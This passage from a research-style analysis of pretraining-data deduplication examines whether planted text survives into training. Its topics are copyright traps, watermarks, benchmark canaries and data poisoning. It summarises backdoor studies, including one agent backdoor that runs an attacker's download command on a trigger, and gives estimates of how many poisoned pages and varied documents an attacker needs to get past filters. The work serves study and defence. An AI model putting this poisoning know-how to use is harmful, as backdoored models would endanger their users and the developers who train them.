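The estimates above are for a single search, but corpora keep growing. If a developer adds 100 equal-sized snapshots one at a time and searches the whole corpus again after each addition, the program processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 snapshots, about 50 times the final corpus. For suffix arrays, this raises the estimate from $12,000–25,000 to between $620,000 and $1.2 million, or a third to two-thirds of the cost of the Olmo pretraining run. Searching only the new snapshot avoids most of this cost but misses all text repeated from earlier snapshots.

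The argument from cost is strongest in this case, but the case applies only to developers who need a fully deduplicated corpus after every release. A developer who trains one large model a year can wait and search for duplicates once.

PUFFER, which avoids this repeated work, also records which dataset each entry in its index came from. If a developer has to withdraw a dataset, for example after a copyright complaint, PUFFER can remove its entries in two milliseconds to about six minutes per band of the index. To restore documents that were rejected as copies of the withdrawn ones, the developer would have to process the affected releases again. PUFFER also compares only whole documents, so it does not solve the problem for passages.

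### Engineering, lost text and uncertain gains

Even a cheap search needs working software. The Olmo developers wrote their own tool for exact and near-duplicate documents and used a separate program for repeated strings. *GneissWeb* describes several changes to Lee and colleagues' program to make it run at scale. Son and colleagues had to fix the published code of an earlier pipeline before they could use it for comparison. A month of an engineer's time probably costs more than the $12,000 estimated for the suffix arrays. But none of these teams reports how long the work took, and later teams can reuse much of the code.

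Developers may also prefer to remove less text. *CCI4.0* gives the clearest evidence, since its developers set a high minimum length to avoid removing too much from shorter texts. This choice saves almost no computation, because the program builds the same suffix array whatever the minimum. Keeping more text was also one reason for DCLM-Baseline's 100 shards.

The benefit of removing passages also varies. Removing repeated lines across all snapshots made FineWeb's models worse, so cost was not the reason to skip that step. Wang and colleagues gained about one point. In Gowtham and colleagues' tests, the average score of a 530-million-parameter model rose from 42.43 to 45.45 when they added deduplication to the pipeline. Their filter removed both paragraphs and whole documents, and they trained only one model at each stage, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing passages.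 A developer who had already removed duplicate documents could reasonably expect a smaller improvement and spend the time on something else.

### Which cost matters at each level

No cost seems to matter much for exact duplicate documents. The Olmo developers searched the whole corpus for them before running MinHash because this made deduplication faster overall, even though MinHash would have found the same copies.

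For near-duplicate documents, the main burdens have been memory use and repeated processing. Splitting the corpus to save memory leaves many copies behind. Yang and colleagues tested PUFFER on 2.5 billion documents, divided into 100 batches, from the pool that the Olmo developers had released after their own deduplication. PUFFER removed about 2% of the first batch but about 40% of the last ones, mostly because they matched documents in earlier batches. Many of the removed documents were probably copies that the Olmo developers had put in different shards. PUFFER also uses a looser test, which treats any two documents that match in one band as duplicates, so some of the 40% would not have counted as duplicates under the Olmo rule.

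To find exact repeated passages, developers build suffix arrays in shards because memory is limited and distributed software is hard to write. These constraints don't explain why few developers count repeated lines across the whole corpus, since that takes little compute. More likely, developers worry about losing useful text and doubt the benefit.

Processor time seems to be the main obstacle only for altered passages. The argument's conclusion also holds best for them, because a developer who ran a complete exact search would still leave most altered copies in the corpus.

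Public evidence rules out processor time as the main reason for limiting exact searches, at least for developers who train large models. The other reasons are much less clear, because developers rarely explain why they left a step out, and none of the reports in the table compares the full cost of deduplication, including staff time, with its benefit. There is no evidence either way for the closed laboratories.

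## Whether injected text survives into training

Some people put text on the web so that language models will learn it. A publisher may plant a unique passage, called a canary, in its articles to test later whether a developer trained on them. An attacker may plant documents to change how a model behaves, an attack called poisoning.

Planted text can survive every cleaning step and still be too rare for the model to learn, and text that affects a model in an experiment may never get past a developer's filters. Most studies test either whether planted text gets into a corpus or whether it affects the model, but not both.

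### From a web page to the model

Planted text has to get through five steps. A crawler must fetch the page and the extraction program must keep the text. The page must pass the developer's quality filters. Deduplication must leave the text in place, the developer must sample the document for training, and the model must learn from it. The first four steps determine how often the model reads the text:

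expected readings = n × P(extracted) × P(passes filters) × P(kept) × m

Here n is the number of pages that carry the text, P(kept) is the chance that a given copy survives deduplication, and m is the average number of times training uses a remaining document. If the developer trains on only part of the corpus, m can be below 1. For the best pages in *Olmo 3*, m was as high as 7.

Deduplication differs from the other steps because a copy's chance of being kept depends on how many copies there are. A quality filter treats a page the same way however many copies it has. Global deduplication that keeps one copy of each text gives each of 1,000 copies a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kept, but it always keeps a text that occurs once.

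Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated these chances for comments on web pages. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead, they took pages from a Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind Olmo 3. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Three sets of filters, for the form of the text, its language and its quality, then passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, or 5.5% overall. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends in the corpus is therefore:

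0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. The real number may be higher, because many sites require an account. In a larger count by the same team, at most 23% of the pages with comments let visitors post without one. If an attacker can post only on those pages, the chance falls to about 0.03% and the number of attempts rises to more than 800,000.

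The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a planted comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Advertisements fail at the first step because most advertising slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's code. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million slots in the same snapshot.

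The study is much less informative about deduplication. A search for duplicate documents made no difference to survival, but a snapshot contains about three billion pages, so a sample of this size would hold few duplicates. The team did not search for duplicate passages.

### The 1,000 pages, method by method

The table shows how much the choice of method matters in the running example. It gives the expected number of copies, out of 1,000, that remain when a developer uses one method alone. The passage has 100 tokens, and the pages in versions (b) to (d) have 1,000 tokens each and cover different subjects. In version (c), one copy is the original and each of the others differs from it in ten random places. The passage-level searches look for 50 identical tokens in a row.

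| Version | Document-level, whole corpus | Passage-level, 100 random shards | Passage-level, whole corpus | Semantic, whole pages | Semantic, passage by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The whole page is a copy | 1 | 100, or practically 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) Same passage, different pages | 1,000 | 100, or practically 0 | 1 | About 1,000 | Unknown |
| (c) Slightly altered passage, different pages | 1,000 | Nearly 1,000 | About 990 | About 1,000 | Unknown |
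| (d) Paraphrased passage, different pages | 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | Unknown |

The value in the sharded column is 100 if the program keeps one copy per shard and nearly 0 under the stricter rule in Wang and colleagues' formula.

The last column has no numbers for three versions because the result depends on the similarity threshold and on where the program cuts each page into passages.

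Deduplication settings used in practice can also leave more copies than the table suggests. For example, the 500-byte minimum in *Olmo 3* is too high to catch the passage in version (b). But the copies left in versions (c) and (d) add less to memorisation than exact copies would, as Shilov and colleagues found.

### Copyright traps

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect whether a model trained on a particular work. The rights holder repeats a made-up passage, called a copyright trap, within the work, much as mapmakers used to add fake streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. If a model predicts the passage better than similar unpublished passages, it has probably trained on the work.

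The team tested the method in a real training run, working with the developers of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They added traps to 7,500 public-domain books, with a different trap in each book, and later checked how well the model's predictions separated the traps from similar unused passages. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance, for traps written by another language model:

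| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Only long traps with many copies were clearly detectable. An AUC of 0.748 is a clear signal across hundreds of books but weak evidence about any one of them. It is still much better than the 0.513 and 0.524 that two existing methods of detecting training data reached on books without traps.

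The model trained on the books twice, so a trap with 1,000 copies appeared 2,000 times in training, or about once every 1.5 billion tokens. In a run the size of Olmo 3's, the 1,000 copies of the running example would appear about a quarter as often. A larger model might make up for this by memorising more easily.

Document-level deduplication does not affect these traps, since each book is different. A passage-level search would remove almost all of them, even if the corpus were split into shards, because each book goes into a single shard and the search would find all 1,000 copies together. It would leave one copy or none. With one copy, the AUC was 0.550.

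A news publisher could instead put one copy of a trap in each of 1,000 articles, as in version (b). A sharded search that kept one copy per shard would then leave about 100 copies, and the table gives an AUC of 0.639 for that number. The table's figures come from copies within one book, so the AUC might be somewhat higher or lower for copies spread over many articles.

Quality filters may also remove injected text. Meeus and colleagues report that existing rule-based and perplexity filters did not affect their traps. But the books averaged 98,000 tokens, and 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000, so the copies make up about half of an average book after injection. A filter against documents with a lot of internal repetition, like the one in the Olmo pipeline, could well reject such a book.

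The team acknowledges that traps are vulnerable to passage-level deduplication. In 2024 it argued that traps would remain useful because most developers deduplicated only whole documents, and because removing repeated passages was expensive and could harm the model. Expense is now a much weaker reason to expect developers to leave exact matches in place.

### Traps with small variations

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested in *Mosaic Memory* whether the copies of a trap have to be identical. They inserted 100-token traps into 100 books totaling 8.7 million tokens, with ten copies per book, and then trained the finished CroissantLLM further on these books. The AUC was 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.87 when four tokens were replaced in each copy after the first, and 0.68 when 32 were replaced. With a single copy, it was 0.59.

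Slightly varied copies brought about 90% of the improvement that exact copies did. A search for identical strings would miss many of them. This makes near-copies a privacy risk, but it could also make traps more durable.

The experiment does not show that ten varied copies would be enough in a real training run. It used one copy every 870,000 tokens, which is about 1,700 times as dense as the most frequent traps in the original CroissantLLM run, where ten exact copies did little better than chance. The comparison between exact and varied copies is more likely to carry over than the AUC values. If it does, a rights holder would still need hundreds or thousands of copies, and each would have to survive the other cleaning steps.

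### Random strings as watermarks

The AUC measures how well a test works across many traps, but a rights holder in a dispute needs to know how likely a false alarm is in one case. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, propose a method that limits this likelihood. A publisher adds a random string of characters to many of its documents before releasing them, then compares a model's loss on that string with its loss on thousands of other random strings. If the model never trained on the documents, its loss on the chosen string is no more likely to be low than its loss on any other. The publisher can therefore keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% by requiring the loss to be lower than on 95% of the other strings.

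In the team's own training runs, a string in 256 documents became harder to detect as the training data grew, but stayed easy to detect if the model grew too. The team also tested BLOOM, a much larger model with 176 billion parameters trained on about 366 billion tokens, using file hashes, which look random and which programmers often post online. The team could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the corpus. One 128-character hash gave a very strong signal with only 12 occurrences, but two hashes with many occurrences gave weak signals because most of their copies were in the same document.

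These hashes are evidence about survival as well as learning. The team counted them in the finished corpus, so the hashes had already survived its developers' cleaning. Matching that frequency in a training run the size of Olmo 3's would take roughly 1,500 occurrences, assuming only the ratio of copies to tokens matters.

Deduplication is less likely to remove a short string than a 100-token trap, but a short string is also harder to detect in the model, and the longest hashes gave the strongest signals. Tokenizers usually split random text into pieces of two or three characters, so a 128-character hash probably exceeds the usual 50-token minimum for deduplication, while a 32-character hash does not.

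*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to run planted texts through deduplication filters. It used 10 million tokens from Dolma, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. A search for repeated strings missed ten copies of a 10-character string and removed about half of 25 identical 100-token passages. A filter that kept only the first copy would have left one passage, so the partial removal probably reflects how this filter handled matches in its single pass. A document-level search missed both kinds of text.

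The team also tested 25 texts of 100 tokens that all described the same invented dish, the "Heritage Pie", in different words. Both filters left these texts in place. So did a stricter filter built to find watermarks, although it caught the other two kinds of text. But 25 texts may be too few for a model to learn the invented facts. In separate training runs with 100 million tokens, a small model reliably preferred the invented facts to alternatives once it had trained on 256 documents about them. The preference weakened when the team increased the training data to a billion tokens.

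### The BIG-bench identifier

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 test tasks that Google and several hundred outside contributors released in 2022, marks its task files with a random 36-character identifier so that developers can find and discard every document that contains it. The identifier follows a notice that benchmark data should not appear in training corpora. If a model can reproduce the identifier, its developer probably did not discard all of those documents.

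The identifier is well below 50 tokens, and the whole notice is only about 100 characters, far below the Olmo minimum of 500 bytes. A search for long repeated strings will therefore usually miss the notice, as will document-level deduplication if the files around it differ. A program that counts identical lines across the whole corpus could find it.

Removing the repeated text would do harm in this case. If a program deletes the notice as a repeated line but keeps the test questions, a search for the identifier will no longer find them. Developers should look for such identifiers before they remove repeated passages. The search takes little compute, but developers have to choose to run it. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had entered the model's training data by mistake.

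### How many poisoned documents a model needs

Traps and watermarks repeat the same words, while most recent poisoning experiments use documents that differ from one another. The usual aim of these experiments is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that is hard to notice in ordinary testing because it appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger training runs require more poisoned documents to backdoor a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

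The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the required number is constant, a larger corpus gives attackers more places to put documents without requiring them to write more.

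Souly and colleagues trained their models on at most about 40 tokens per parameter, while the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 170, so the number of poisoned documents an attack needs could rise in longer runs. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with similar attacks, a model's sensitivity to poison depended on its size and how far training had progressed. Souly and colleagues also found that a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, gradually faded when training continued on clean text.

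They did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had tested this by poisoning a fixed share of the data. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The attack that makes a model produce gibberish still had a measurable effect at 0.001%.

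### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour than producing gibberish, this time in agents, which are models that can run commands on a user's computer. The team, from Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design and 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. They replaced or supplemented 0.1% of the text with documents stating, in many contexts, that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. Every later stage of training used clean data.

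One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which can occur in a user's own request. After all the training stages, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 92.7% of the test prompts containing this trigger. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so for 10.5%. On ordinary requests, the agents almost never produced the command.

These percentages count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7%, and about 0.35% would give 10.5%. The true average rates are at least this high and may be higher, because a prompt counts only once even if many of its attempts succeed. Counting over 32 attempts is reasonable for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger, but it is less useful for estimating the risk in a single use.

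The amount of poison was also large. At 0.1%, it was about 500,000 documents, compared with 250 in the gibberish experiments. When the team tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger, 2,500 documents produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts. Each smaller test used a single training run, and chance clearly mattered, since the run chosen for comparison at 0.1% scored 20.0% while three such runs averaged 10.5%. The number of documents needed therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour, and nobody has shown that a few hundred can reliably make an agent run a command.

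Success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the two larger ones, although all three trained on the same number of poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a different behaviour, when they trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments favouring one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% poison, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without poison. After post-training, it did so in 54.0% of comparisons, against 51.3% without poison. About 40% of the effect remained after post-training in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in the two largest. It is therefore too early to conclude that larger models are always easier to poison.

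### Survival is an assumption

Souly and colleagues inserted their poisoned documents directly into the training data at random points, and Hu and colleagues added theirs to FineWeb, which its developers had already filtered and deduplicated. Neither team passed the documents through a real cleaning pipeline, so the studies show what poisoned documents do once they are in the training data, but not how likely they are to get there.

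The deduplication methods in the table would probably keep most of these documents. In the gibberish experiments, the documents had different openings and different random text, and shared only a short trigger. The documents in the agent experiments shared a rule and a short command but covered many topics. They most resemble version (d). Quality filters may be a bigger obstacle than deduplication for the gibberish documents, since they are partly meant to remove such text. The agent documents look like ordinary technical writing, so a filter would be less likely to reject them.

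The comments in the training experiments by Graf and colleagues, by contrast, relied on repetition. For each pair of companies, the team used 40 short comments totaling roughly 2,000 tokens. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a poison rate of 0.1% means 52 million tokens, or about 26,000 copies of each comment. Even at the lowest rate, 0.001%, each comment appeared about 260 times. The team measured the survival of single comments separately from the effect of training on many copies. Between those two stages, a global search for repeated paragraphs could remove all but one copy of each comment.

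### Whether cheaper passage-level deduplication would stop poisoning

If removing repeated passages from a whole corpus were free and every developer did it, copyright traps in their original form would stop working, and so would an attack that posted the same paragraph on thousands of sites. But all 250 documents in the gibberish experiments and most of the 500,000 in the agent experiments would probably remain, because they share very little wording.

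Duplicate searches that take less compute could therefore hurt rights holders more than attackers. A trap or watermark needs distinctive text that its owner can test for later, and repeating that text is the simplest way to make a model remember it. An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour does not need the model to memorise any particular document.

A defender of deduplication can reply that it still makes attacks harder, because copying one comment is easier than writing hundreds of different ones. Suppose an attacker posted the same comment on 190,000 pages and 250 copies passed the quality filters. A global search for duplicates that kept one copy would remove the other 249. If the attack relies on the model memorising exact words, rewording the comment also makes each copy less effective, so the attacker would need to place more of them.

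This reply is right about crude attacks, but language models have made varied text easy to produce. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiments came to only 420,000 tokens, and Hu and colleagues used a language model to write all of theirs. Finding places to publish the text and getting it past the filters is probably harder than writing it. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the comments' survival.

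Counting repeated passages across the whole corpus could also help developers detect injected text, because it reveals when the same unusual text appears on many unrelated sites. Most such text will be harmless boilerplate, but a developer could have people or models inspect the suspicious cases before deleting the copies. Developers could count web addresses in the same way. The documents in the agent experiments all pointed to one address, which would be conspicuous if 500,000 otherwise unrelated pages mentioned it. No published study has tested how well this would work, and 250 mentions would be much harder to notice.

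Semantic deduplication suits this problem better. Comparing whole documents could still miss a single instruction that they share. Comparing passages might find it, but would also group many legitimate pages that state the same fact. Neither poisoning team tested semantic deduplication.

### Other defences

Some defences act before deduplication. Graf and colleagues suggest extracting comments separately from the main text so a developer can remove them or filter them more strictly. A developer can also give less weight to pages that anyone can edit, and compare snapshots to see which text appeared recently. Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast visitors post, and remove repetitive comments. These measures reduce an attacker's chances even if every comment is different, but the developer also loses some useful discussion.

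Some developers already rewrite web pages with a language model to get more training text, and this removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages containing planted text. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages, a trigger string in 6.7%, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore much better at removing strange wording than false or biased claims. It would also destroy most legitimate watermarks made of random characters.

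Post-training on clean data was not a reliable defence in the agent experiments. The 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 92.0% of the prompts with the file-path trigger after the first stage of post-training, and for 92.7% after the last. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions while it is in use. A system can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. Such checks can stop a harmful command even if nobody knows what triggered it or which documents the model learned it from. They are less useful against a model that gives biased advice, because there is no command to block.

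### Campaigns on the open web

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit of Common Crawl found pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. The researchers consider the network almost certainly an attempt to shape the answers of language models. A page in Common Crawl still has to pass each developer's filters and deduplication before it is used in training, but the audit also found signs that models had taken in some of the material.

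Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to feed deliberately faulty text, including code with subtle errors, to the crawlers that collect training data. There is no public evidence that it has changed any model. Developers could block its known sources, and their quality filters may remove its text. The experiments with 250 documents do not predict the effect of any text that gets through, because those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, while scattered errors in code do not reinforce one another in that way.
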